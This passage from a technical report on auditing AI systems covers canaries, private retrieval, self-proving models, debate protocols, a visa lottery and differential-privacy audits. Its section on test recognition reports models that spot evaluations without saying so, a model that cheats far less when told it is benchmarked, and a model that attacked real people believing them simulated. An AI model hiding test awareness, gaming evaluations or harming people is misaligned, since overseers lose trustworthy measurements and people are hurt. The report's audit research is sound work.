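2. The developer answers all of them and sends the auditor a commitment to the answers.
3. The auditor picks a random subset, retrieves those answers privately and calculates the disparity.

Each retrieval query took about a millisecond on a 128-kilobyte database, which can hold about a million yes-or-no marks. The auditor learns no more answers than in an ordinary audit, which protects the developer's secrets.

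The simpler commitments and challenges described earlier also prevent the developer from tailoring its answers to the selection. With private retrieval, the developer additionally never learns the selection, so the auditor can reuse the same canaries.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let N_min be the size of the smaller group in the candidate set. Godinot and colleagues prove that a developer can pass with probability at least 1 − δ (here δ is a permitted chance of failure) by changing

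(|d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

answers. The square root is a safety margin. The developer does not know which answers the auditor will read, so it has to allow for a sample that happens to show more disparity than the full set.

In the lender example, suppose the 400 people come from a balanced candidate set of 2,000, and the developer wants a 95% chance of passing. The margin is 21 percentage points, so the formula gives 220 changes instead of two. But the permitted disparity is only 5 points, and a disparity can't go below zero, so the developer can usefully remove at most all 6 points, which takes 60 changes.

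The theorem gives a number of changes that is enough, but a developer may need fewer. Ten changes would reduce the disparity in the candidate set to the permitted 5 points. Ten in 2,000 is the same share as two in 400 (0.5%), so canaries would be no more likely to detect the changes. The developer would pass about 49% of the time after ten changes and 74% after 60, compared with 40% if it changed nothing (own calculation, normal approximation). Hiding the selection therefore makes cheating easier to detect mainly when the developer wants to be fairly sure of passing. Testing 400 people is also too few for a 5-point limit, since a lender with no disparity would fail a quarter of the time.

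Godinot and colleagues tried the protocol on data about credit card defaults, reoffending (the COMPAS dataset) and hate speech on Twitter (HateDay). They simulated a developer who wanted to hide half of its disparity, and an auditor who read half of the candidate set. The table shows five of the seven comparisons, with 50 canaries:

| Data and groups compared | Original disparity, points | Smaller group's share | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, R²esPIR |
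|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 16.4 | 34% | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 14.8 | 19% | 44% | 68% |
| Credit, gender | 2.8 | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| Credit, marriage | 0.9 | 46% | 8% | 15% |
| HateDay, language | 0.8 | 8% | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The improvement of up to twofold follows from the set-up. In all seven comparisons, the safety margin was larger than the permitted disparity, so the simulated developer removed all of its disparity under R²esPIR but only half of it in the ordinary audit. It therefore changed twice the share of answers under R²esPIR.

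The last two rows show the effect of group size. The disparities are almost equal, but detection is more than five times as likely for marriage as for language, because a developer can alter a small group's rate by changing few answers. Godinot and colleagues suggest drawing a fixed number from each group and having the developer answer for the smallest group first. Placing the canaries in the small group would also help. In HateDay, 50 canaries there would raise the chance of detection from 2.8% to about 29%. The developer could respond by altering answers in the larger group, but would have to alter about 11 times as many (own calculation).

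Hiding which questions count helps less with the medical claim. To reduce a 3% failure rate to 1% in a candidate set of 5,300 questions, the developer has to replace about 106 answers, or 2%. If it knew which 530 questions counted, it could replace just seven of those answers, or 1.3%. With 50 random canaries and q = 0.8, hidden selection therefore raises the chance of detection from 41% to 55% (own calculation, assuming that the auditor knows the canaries' deployed answers). The developer can still answer the entire candidate set with a more careful model. Only canaries or proof of the model's identity can reveal that.

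In a stronger version, the auditor would send its own encrypted questions, and the committed model would answer them without the developer being able to read them. The developer would have no candidate set to prepare for, but running a model on encrypted data is still very slow and often requires changes to the model.

### The encryption behind R²esPIR

The protocol's secrecy depends on the difficulty of a problem called learning with errors. An attacker sees many linear equations in the same unknown numbers, each with a small random error added, and has to find the unknowns. This would be school algebra without the errors, but they make it closely related to hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

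If somebody found a fast way to solve lattice problems, the developer could decrypt the auditor's queries. A break after the audit would expose the old canaries but could not change the result. A break during the audit would do more damage if the commitment depended on the same problem, because the developer might then also be able to alter its answers. A separate hash-based commitment would guard against that. The auditor should check its key sizes against the best known attacks before each audit. If lattice-based encryption fails, the auditor could use a form of private retrieval that splits the database among several servers and keeps queries secret against any amount of computing power, as long as the servers do not collude.

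### Changing the system after the audit

A developer can also answer every question honestly and replace the model afterwards. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, ask how much an auditor with only black-box access can do about this. Their answer rests on several conditions:

- The system makes yes-or-no decisions about two groups, and the auditor measures the disparity between them.
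- The auditor knows what type of model the developer uses, but not which particular model.
- The developer may switch to any other model of that type, provided it gives the same answers to the questions in the audit. Otherwise the auditor could expose the switch by repeating them.
- Models of that type are flexible enough to reproduce any pattern of answers.

Under these conditions the audit answers reveal nothing about the answers to other questions. The auditor can measure how far the disparity might differ between two models that both match the audit. This spread is

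2 − (share of group 1 tested + share of group 0 tested)

An auditor who tests 10% of each group is left with a spread of 1.8 out of a possible 2. The formula depends only on how many are tested in each group, so choosing the questions cleverly, or in response to earlier answers, works no better than drawing them at random. A weaker version of the result applies to models that can match any test up to a certain size and still make few errors elsewhere, as many large models can.

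In experiments with four types of model and three datasets, more flexible models left the auditor with a wider spread, which came close to 2 on two of the datasets. Godinot's draft doctoral thesis, *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, reports that evasion usually reduced the accuracy of the developer's model by less than 1%.

A random sample of honest answers still measures the current system's rate as accurately as before. The theorem concerns only what that sample guarantees about a later system, and the proof does not cover chat assistants. An assistant could still give prepared answers to 530 known questions and behave differently on others. The auditor's check is also weaker, because repeating a question does not expose a switch if the answers vary anyway.

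Godinot's thesis treats the possible replies as a search for the smallest assumption beyond black-box access. Private labels are one such assumption. The auditor in the 2024 result knows the type of model, but Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out that the developer knows it too, so this knowledge fails for the same reason as a public test set. For the medical claim, the most direct reply is to remove the developer's freedom to switch models by making it commit to one and checking the public service against that commitment.

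### When the model itself recognises a test

The model itself can also treat the auditor differently, without anyone intending it, if it has learned to tell tests from ordinary use. Proofs of identity still succeed, because the answers come from the committed system, which would give the same answer to anyone who sent the same text.

Language models have for some time held internal information that distinguishes tests from real use. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found that simple classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones using the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. Later models also recognise tests in practice. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites British government tests in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the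 figures were 72% and 11%. An auditor who looked only for models saying they suspected a test would therefore have concluded that recognition was declining, when it had risen.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored.

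Whether a model recognises a test matters to an audit only if that changes its answers. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls a model invariant if it behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test. In Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, reviewers linked internal signs of test recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema notes that Anthropic published almost nothing about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

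*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which models could complete a task by cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The experiment used one artificial task, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

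A model can also be wrong about being tested. During a British security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a simulation, since it might behave worse when it doesn't.

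### Whether test results still carry over to the public

An auditor can no longer assume that a model behaves in use as it did in a test. How much this matters depends on where the test questions come from. If the auditor draws real messages at random and runs them with the same hidden instructions, tools and earlier conversation, nothing in the text can mark them as a test. The model would have been just as likely to treat a message as a test when the user first sent it. The medical claim specifies real messages, so auditing it largely avoids the problem, provided that the auditor does not correct the spelling or remove the context.

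Tests of AI agents are easier for the model to recognise, because the auditor often has to build an artificial environment where the agent can do no damage. The 96% figure comes from alignment tests, so it does not measure how often the model would suspect that a question about painkillers was a test, or how often it suspects a test in ordinary use. An auditor would need that last rate to judge how much the tests stood out.

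A model may also recognise generated questions as tests. Its failure rate on them can differ from its rate on real questions by up to Couteau and colleagues' τ, the distance between the generated and real populations. If a model suspected a test on 96% of generated questions and 10% of real ones, τ would be at least 86 percentage points, and the bound would be useless (own calculation; the 10% is assumed). The auditor can therefore detect unrealistic generated questions easily by comparing how often the model suspects a test on each set.

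The auditor can also repeat peralice's experiment, sending the same questions with and without a line that announces a test. A difference in the failure rates shows that the model is not invariant. Finding no difference is much weaker evidence that it is invariant. If the model already classifies 96% of the questions as likely tests, the added line can change that classification for only the other 4%, and the two rates could match even if the model behaves quite differently with the public.

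## Standards that every answer must meet

If a rule says that a chat assistant must never disclose another user's medical records, no number of test runs can establish that the assistant obeys it. Even after the 2,995 clean runs that support a failure-rate limit of 0.1%, an assistant that answers a million questions a day could still disclose records 1,000 times a day (own calculation). A low average failure rate also gives a user no assurance about the particular answer on the screen.

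A system can pass thousands of tests and still have a systematic fault. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes small trained components of language models that answer yes-or-no questions about chains of statements. One component answered all 3,000 random tests correctly when it was allowed to run until it had finished. In normal use the model reads the answer earlier, and at that point the component was wrong on chains of four or more statements. A mathematical check rejected the component.

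### Answers that come with a proof

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding the factors of 8,633 by trial means dividing it by 24 prime numbers, from 2 to 89. Once someone reports that the factors are 89 and 97, anyone can confirm it with one multiplication. The check works regardless of how many random seeds the finder tried or whether the finder is honest.

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to supply such evidence with each answer. They call these self-proving models. Their example is the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. Suppose the model answers that this number is 53 for 212 and 159. As proof it gives two more numbers, 1 and −1. The verifier, a short program, makes two checks:

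- 53 divides both 212 and 159.
- 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.

Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides the sum in the second check, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. If the model had answered 51, no pair of numbers would have passed both checks. The checks take two multiplications, an addition and two divisions, which is less work than finding the divisor.

More complicated problems may need several rounds of questions from the verifier. In every case, people write the verifier by hand and prove that, for every input, an honest prover can convince it of any correct answer and no prover can convince it of an incorrect one with probability above the soundness error s. The second guarantee holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power and the verifier's code, provided that it cannot predict the verifier's random questions. The proofs in "Making the developer do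 most of the testing" are instead about average rates, and they let an auditor accept a system that sometimes fails.

The model itself has no such guarantee. It may answer wrongly, or answer correctly but fail to prove it. Amit and colleagues therefore measure its "Verifiability", the probability that the verifier accepts its answer to a randomly drawn question. A model with Verifiability β is correct at least β − s of the time. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) likewise distinguishes correctness from checkability, since a model can get some problems wrong and still give sound proofs for others.

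### How often a small model could prove its answers

Amit and colleagues trained a small language model, with 6.3 million weights, to find greatest common divisors of numbers up to 10,000. They tested it on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training method | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Imitating accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards whenever the verifier accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
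| Imitating proofs with intermediate steps written out | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The soundness error is zero here, so every answer with an accepted proof is correct. A rejection is much harder to interpret. In the second row, the model failed to prove 39.7% of its answers, but about 3% of those unproved answers were wrong. In the last row, it failed to prove 4.0% of its answers, and about 35% of those unproved answers were wrong (own calculation).

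Rewarding accepted proofs took more than a month on one machine in this experiment. The approach has since become widespread under the name "reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards". A model trained this way may still give the public answers without proofs, in which case users must again rely on its average accuracy.

The method lets an auditor examine the verifier instead of the model. If a service releases only answers that the verifier has accepted, the auditor has to examine the verifier once and make sure that the service always runs it. Users can also run it themselves. When s is zero, the developer may replace the model or choose its seeds freely, because neither can make a false answer pass. If s is one in 1,000, however, a developer who can retry a false answer 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting it accepted (own calculation, assuming fresh random questions each time).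 The auditor would have to limit retries or require a much smaller s.

A developer could comply by withholding every answer, so a regulator who wants a useful service must also require the system to answer a minimum share of questions. That share is an average, which the auditor can measure by ordinary sampling.

### When the verifier is itself trained

Nobody can write a short, exact verifier for most tasks people give a language model. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) instead trains a weaker model as the verifier, to query a stronger model and accept or reject its answers.

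They prove that, in an idealised version of this training, a verifier and prover form a valid proof system exactly when the two reach a certain equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the verifier commits to a strategy first, the prover responds in its own interest, and the verifier's strategy is close to the best possible given that response. The result requires the verifier to minimise its error on the worst possible question, but ordinary training minimises the average error over a limited set of examples and may not reach the equilibrium.

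In the main experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a Python program met a description in ordinary language. Each task had one working solution and one with a subtle bug that another model had inserted, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. Both models have long been superseded. The best methods raised the verifier's accuracy by around 11% compared with a verifier trained to work alone. Part of that gain may come from the training procedure, because changing the procedure also made the lone verifier much more accurate.

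Hammond and Adam-Day approximated worst-case performance by running each test item ten times and counting the items on which the verifier was wrong every time. Most of their methods reduced this number. But the count covers only the programs they tested and the provers they trained, unlike a proof of soundness, which covers every program and prover. A developer with a better prover might find arguments that fool the verifier on items it used to get right. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their work should not yet "be understood as guaranteeing safety".

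A model that acts as verifier may also give the same answer different grades on different runs. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), two open models graded the same mathematical proofs repeatedly. The share of proofs on which all the grades agreed fell slowly as the number of grades rose to seven. A developer who could resubmit a rejected proof would benefit from this inconsistency.

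If a trained verifier makes mistakes, it is safer for it to reject correct proofs than to accept false ones. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) accordingly requires soundness but allows the verifier to reject some correct proofs. Without a soundness guarantee, the auditor has to test the verifier on a sample and can again certify only an error rate.

### Debates that settle questions of judgement

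Another approach keeps a fixed procedure but has people do the parts that need judgement. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) consider long computations that use human opinions along the way. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The review must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and only people can judge what counts as a clear flaw.

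Standard interactive proofs need a mathematically precise definition of the task, and their main theorems fail when a computation consults a source of answers that nobody can look inside. Brown-Cohen and colleagues restore the guarantee by adding a second prover, so that debater A defends a result and debater B disputes it. If people always gave the same answer to the same question, A could write out every step, B could point to a faulty one, and people would have to judge only that step.

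But people differ, so each judgement has a probability. Suppose 75% of qualified readers would say that a certain study has a clear flaw. The debate then handles each step as follows:

1. A states the probability of a "yes", given everything decided so far. Here an honest A says 0.75.
2. A copy of each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. Neither copy can see the other's number.
3. The procedure adds the two numbers and drops any whole part. For example, 0.62 + 0.75 = 1.37 becomes 0.37.
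4. If the result is at most the stated probability, the answer at this step is "yes". Since 0.37 is below 0.75, the study counts as flawed and A leaves it out.
5. B can accept the step or stop the debate. If B stops it, the verifier puts the question to many people and compares the share who say "yes" with A's figure. A loses if the two differ by more than a set margin, and wins otherwise.

If B never objects, the verifier accepts the result of the last step. The shared number is random if at least one debater is honest, as in the coin toss by telephone. A can therefore cheat only by misstating a probability, which B can challenge.

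An honest debater A wins with probability at least 3/5, and a false claim wins with probability at most 2/5, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result reduces both error rates. About 67 debates bring each below 5% (own calculation, assuming independent debates).

The amount of human judgement needed does not grow with the length of the computation, but even in the most favourable case the published constants require about 20 million human answers whenever B stops a debate (own calculation). A version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked by computer uses different constants. Brown-Cohen and colleagues intended the human answers mainly for training. In everyday use the debaters would still argue, but without human answers. Users would trust A's answer unless B objected, so each answer would be only as reliable as B.

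### Small errors that change the result

A can only estimate what people would say, so its stated probabilities will be slightly wrong even if it is honest. The guarantee holds only if such errors have a limited effect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues express this as a Lipschitz condition:

change in the probability of the final result < K × largest change in any judgement probability

With K = 2, an error of 1 percentage point in the judgements changes the result by less than 2 points. The number of human answers needed grows with K², so for a computation of T steps, the debate saves human work only if K is far below √T.

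A contract review can violate the condition. Suppose a contract passes only if readers approve all 1,000 of its clauses. If each clause has a 99.99% chance of approval, the contract passes about 90% of the time. At 99.9% per clause, it passes about 37% of the time. Lowering each clause's chance by 0.09 percentage points therefore lowers the contract's chance by about 54 points, so K is at least about 600. If each judgement is one step, √T is only about 32. Asking five readers about each clause and taking the majority would reduce K to about 15 (own calculation, assuming that readers err independently).

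A standard that every part of an answer must meet is awkward to audit because it magnifies small errors. One example is a rule that a single bad clause is enough to fail a contract.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Doubly-efficient debate also requires A to write out an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. Older designs don't require this. A splits a claim into parts, B chooses which part to examine, and they repeat this until the remaining question is simple, but a dishonest debater can exploit the splitting.

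Suppose A claims that the product of two huge primes is itself prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, so B knows that one of the ten claims is false. But nobody knows a fast way to find the factors, so B can't tell which one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

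*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes B's task. B only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true, not find the flaw. A then picks a part and says whether B's estimate is too high or too low. In the example, B can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and give each a 10% chance of being the false one. That is enough to reject the overall claim. A can't locate the false claim either, so it will probably pick a true one, where B's estimate is off by only 10 points and A earns little.

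An honest A needs an argument that tolerates small errors in B's estimates. The paper calls an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion follows the majority. Overturning it requires reversing a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of reversal and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4. If one of the ten ranges is reversed at random, each has a 10% chance of reversal and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 10 (own calculation).

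An earlier version of this paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the error. If an argument is unstable, an honest A may lose, but a dishonest A gains nothing, so instability makes the method less useful but not less safe.

The guarantee is still about average accuracy. If suitable arguments exist and training reaches the intended equilibrium, A answers nearly all questions correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not prove that the judge can tell who is right on every question, and they believe that an average guarantee is the best available. This kind of debate therefore cannot assure a regulator that each answer is correct.

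### Who would be the second debater

Another weakness of debate in an audit is that a developer who supplies both debaters can train B to stay silent. The auditor would have to provide B or hire a rival company to provide it, and B would have to be about as capable as A. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that one can count on the debaters being equally capable, or on one of them being truthful.

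They show that one prover is enough if changing a small share of the judgements would not change the result. The developer then cannot reverse the result without falsifying more than that share, which a spot check is likely to expose. In the drug review, the developer would have to falsify at least a sixth of the judgements, so 17 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding a false one (own calculation, ignoring the protocol's other overheads).

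Chen and colleagues, citing an earlier proof, note that no such method can work for every computation. If a result depends on every judgement, the verifier has to check them all. In the 1,000-clause contract, one false approval can hide the only bad clause, and 17 random checks would catch that error less than 2% of the time (own calculation).

### Which standards a verifier can check

A regulator can demand a proof with every answer only if someone can define a correct answer precisely enough for a program to recognise it. Some possible standards meet this test in part:

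| Standard | What a program can check in every answer | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| A benefit payment must follow the formula in the law | The arithmetic | Whether the facts about the claimant are true |
| A dose must stay within an official table | The dose, against the recorded age and weight | Whether the record is complete |
| A quotation must match its source | The wording | Whether the source supports the argument |
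| An answer must not disclose another user's records | Whether it copies passages from them | Whether a paraphrase identifies the patient |
| An answer must not be harmful | A few specific errors | Harmlessness in general |

Checking against a large reference database can be fast. In another protocol by Chen and colleagues, the verifier looks up only one value in a specially encoded copy of the database, but the protocol is secure only against provers with limited computing power.

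For the paracetamol question, the assistant could fill in a form with the time of the last dose, the amount taken that day and the earliest time for another gram. A program would check that at least four hours separate the doses and that the day's total stays within four grams. If the service wrote its advice only from forms that passed this check, it could no longer recommend another gram after one hour to someone whose last dose it had recorded correctly.

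But if the model misreads "an hour ago" as "five hours ago", the program approves the form even though the advice is wrong. *Attention at Absolute Zero* has the same limitation. Its proofs cover what a component does with its input, but how well the model reads the text has to be tested. The program would also approve a normal dose for someone with liver disease who hadn't mentioned it.

Whether an answer is harmless depends on who is asking, what they leave out and what they do next, and physicians sometimes disagree about it. A program could check that every answer tells the user to see a doctor, but an answer could pass that check and still recommend a dangerous dose. The medical claim therefore has to remain a claim about a rate, which the auditor tests on a sample. The regulator can add a rule about doses that a program enforces on every answer.

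## Claims about the randomness itself

Some standards govern the random choice itself. A visa lottery must give every applicant the same chance, and a developer who promises to protect its training data with random noise must add that noise. An operator can break either requirement and still produce results that look ordinary.

### A lottery that nobody could check

The United States awards 50,000 visas a year by lottery to people from countries that send it few immigrants. The 2012 lottery received almost 15 million applications and picked about 100,000 winners, who could then apply for the visas. A new program was supposed to put the applications in random order, but it left them almost in the order they had arrived. As a result, 98% of the winners had applied on the first two days of a thirty-day period, according to the federal appeals court's judgment in *Smirnov v. Clinton* (D.C. Circuit,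 2012). The court upheld the State Department's decision to void the results, which about 22,000 winners had already seen.

The State Department had replaced a commercial statistics program that had worked for years. According to its Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011), the contractor that wrote the new program tested only whether it applied the right limit to each region and drew the right total. Neither test could show whether the order was random.

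Checking the winners' application dates would have exposed the fault. Even if a fifth of all applications had arrived in the first two days, the chance that 20 randomly chosen winners all applied on those days would be about 1 in 100 trillion (own calculation). But if an official had secretly put one friend among the 100,000 winners, no statistical test would have detected it.

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, redesign the lottery so that outsiders can detect this too. The old software took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw. In their version, one seed determines the entire order:

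1. Before applications open, the department publishes commitments to its program and to a secret random number.
2. After applications close, it publishes a commitment to the list of entries.
3. At a public ceremony, other parties produce a second random number. The seed combines the two numbers.
4. The department runs the program, announces the winners and gives a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program, list and seed produce exactly those winners.

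If the list of applicants were public, anyone could repeat the draw. The proof is necessary because applicants want privacy, and because winners in some countries risk reprisals from people who suspect them of having helped the American government. These winners also benefit from a draw that people who did not enter can verify.

Each part of the design prevents a different kind of fraud:

| Missing part | What the operator could do |
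|---|---|
| Committed program | Wait for the seed, then pick a version of the program that favours a friend |
| Committed list | Give a winning entry number to a friend after the draw |
| Jointly produced seed | Try seeds in private until a friend wins, which takes about 150 attempts on average |
| Proof of the result | Announce a winner whom the program did not select |

(The 150 is an own calculation that treats all applicants as one pool.)

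Kroll and colleagues mention an employee of an American lottery association who installed software on the machine that controlled the draw and used what it revealed to buy winning tickets. If several parties had jointly produced the seed, access to one party's machine would not have been enough to predict the draw.

The design has one gap that is hard to close. The department could add invented entries before committing to the list, then give any winning ones to people of its choice. A thousand invented entries among 15 million would have about a 99.9% chance of winning at least one place (own calculation). Kroll and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from secure electronic voting, which faces the same problem with invented voters.

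### A promise about one person's data

Suppose the developer of the medical assistant wants to train it on patients' conversations. A model can memorise parts of its training data, so a patient might worry that someone could extract a conversation from it, or work out that the patient's data was used. Differential privacy is a promise that training would be almost equally likely to produce the same model with or without that patient's data.

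More exactly, let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in that one of them includes one extra person. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair, in either order, and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. With ε = 0.21, a result can become at most 1.23 times as likely. With ε = 1 the limit is 2.7 times, and with ε = 8 it is almost 3,000 times, which is a weak guarantee. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions, often 0.00001.

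The usual way to keep the promise is DP-SGD. During ordinary training, each example pulls the model's weights in some direction. DP-SGD clips any pull that exceeds a fixed length, shortening it to that length, and then adds enough random noise to hide a pull of that size. A proof converts the amount of noise into an upper limit on ε. The proof does not apply if the noise is too small or the clipping is wrong.

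### How an attack puts a floor under epsilon

An auditor can test the promise by trying to guess whether a model's training data included a particular record. The auditor trains many models with the record and many without it, and applies the same guessing rule to each. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of models trained with the record for which the rule outputs "included". The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of models trained without the record for which the rule outputs "included".

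"The rule answers 'included'" describes a set of possible results, so the definition applies to it:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, and therefore ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Applying the definition to the answer "not included" gives a second bound, and the auditor can use whichever is higher. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) sets out both bounds.

Suppose the rule answers "included" for 300 of 1,000 models trained with the record and for 100 of 1,000 trained without it. The ratio of the two rates is 3, so ε appears to be at least ln 3, or about 1.1. To allow for chance, the auditor replaces the true positive rate with its lower confidence bound (27.2%) and the false positive rate with its upper one (12.0%), which lowers the minimum ε to about 0.8. With 95% confidence, the auditor can therefore refute a claim that ε is 0.5, but not a claim that it is 1 (own calculation).

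*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) used this method to refute a published claim. A scheme called Backpropagation Clipping had trained a model to recognise handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy and a stated ε of 0.21. Tramèr and colleagues took one mislabelled image with a checkerboard pattern in the corner, and trained 100,000 models with it added to the data and 100,000 without it. They classified a model as trained with the image whenever its error on that image fell below a threshold.

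| | Trained with the image | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Answered "included" | 4,922 (4.92%) | 174 (0.17%) |
| Cautious limit used for the bound | at least 4,491 | at most 274 |

The cautious limits give ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274), or about 2.8, which is more than 13 times the stated ε of 0.21. If the stated value had been correct, a false positive rate of 0.17% would have meant a true positive rate of at most about 0.22% (own calculation). The chance of error was below one in 10 billion. An audit using 1,000 models, which would take about eight hours on one graphics chip, would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence.

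The cause was a programming error. The software divided one person's possible influence by the number of examples in each training batch, although an earlier step had already accounted for this. Each batch held 4,096 examples, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. The scheme's developers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise, which makes the model considerably less accurate. They had published their code, which made the audit much simpler. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other software.

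### Auditing from one training run

Training a large language model a thousand times for an audit is impractical. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) shows how to audit with a single run by planting many records in the training data at once. Privacy researchers call these records canaries. They are training examples, unlike the canary items described earlier, which are test questions.

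The auditor tosses a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, and the developer then trains the model once. The auditor gives each canary a score, for example how small the model's error on it is. It guesses "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, and may abstain on the rest. If δ is zero, each guess can be right with a probability of at most

e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

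which is 50% for ε = 0, 73% for ε = 1 and 98% for ε = 4. The canaries share one model, so their scores are not independent. Steinke and colleagues prove that the total number of correct guesses is nevertheless no more likely to be high than if each guess had been a separate toss of a coin with that bias. If an auditor gets 750 of 1,000 guesses right, ε is at least about 0.98 with 95% confidence (own calculation, ignoring δ).

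The test of the method used an image classifier, with 5,000 canaries in a training set of 50,000. The auditor could see the weights after every training step and insert artificial updates to them. For models with a proven ε of at most 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit found lower bounds on ε of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At ε = 8, the canaries reduced the classifier's accuracy from 78% to 76%. The lower bounds were well below the proven limits, partly because the method has to allow for training procedures that, in rare cases, leak information about many people at once.

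Later methods get more information from the same run. Mahloujifar and colleagues replaced the original bound with one that fits the usual noise better. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) uses the scores themselves, which tend to follow a bell curve, instead of reducing each to a yes-or-no guess. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats each coin toss as a message sent through a noisy channel to work out when a single run can be enough.

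Many of the published floors are too high, however, because auditors commonly try several thresholds, or several numbers of guesses, and report the highest floor. In *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) simulated audits of a mechanism whose true privacy loss they knew. Floors with a stated 5% chance of error exceeded the true value in up to 19.4% of audits. A regulator who relied on such floors could wrongly accuse up to one honest developer in five.

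They then repeated several published audits, including two that trained many models, by Nasr and colleagues and by Cebere and colleagues. The table compares the floors from each audit's original method with the best ones from a valid method:

| Audit | Original, ε = 1 | Valid, ε = 1 | Original, ε = 8 | Valid, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, many runs | 0.54 | 0.04 | 6.83 | 5.38 |
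| Cebere and colleagues, many runs | 0.72 | 0.49 | 7.11 | 6.60 |
| Steinke and colleagues, one run | 0.55 | 0.36 | 3.57 | 3.1 |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues, one run | 0.70 | 0.47 | 5.18 | 4.39 |

Part of each drop occurs because the valid methods are conservative, erring in fewer than 0.5% of the simulated audits when 5% would have been acceptable. The simplest remedy, used by Tramèr and colleagues, is to choose the threshold on some models and calculate the bound on others. As a default, Dorseuil and colleagues suggest splitting the scores into five parts, choosing a threshold on each part in turn, and dividing the permitted error among the five results. The auditor has to choose the method before seeing any scores, because picking the best of several valid lower bounds brings the bias back.

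An auditor who sees only the finished model gets much weaker results from one run. *UniAud* (2025) warns that such audits may understate the real risk. Black-box audits can do better with many runs. Annamalai and De Cristofaro trained 500 models with a canary and 500 without, from starting weights chosen to make leaks as visible as possible. Dorseuil and colleagues' corrected floor is 8.06 for a proven limit of 10.

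All these tests assume that the developer trains on the canaries. A developer who recognised them could leave them all out. The auditor would then guess right about half the time, and the floor would be close to zero even if the model had memorised every patient's conversation.

### Why a test cannot confirm privacy

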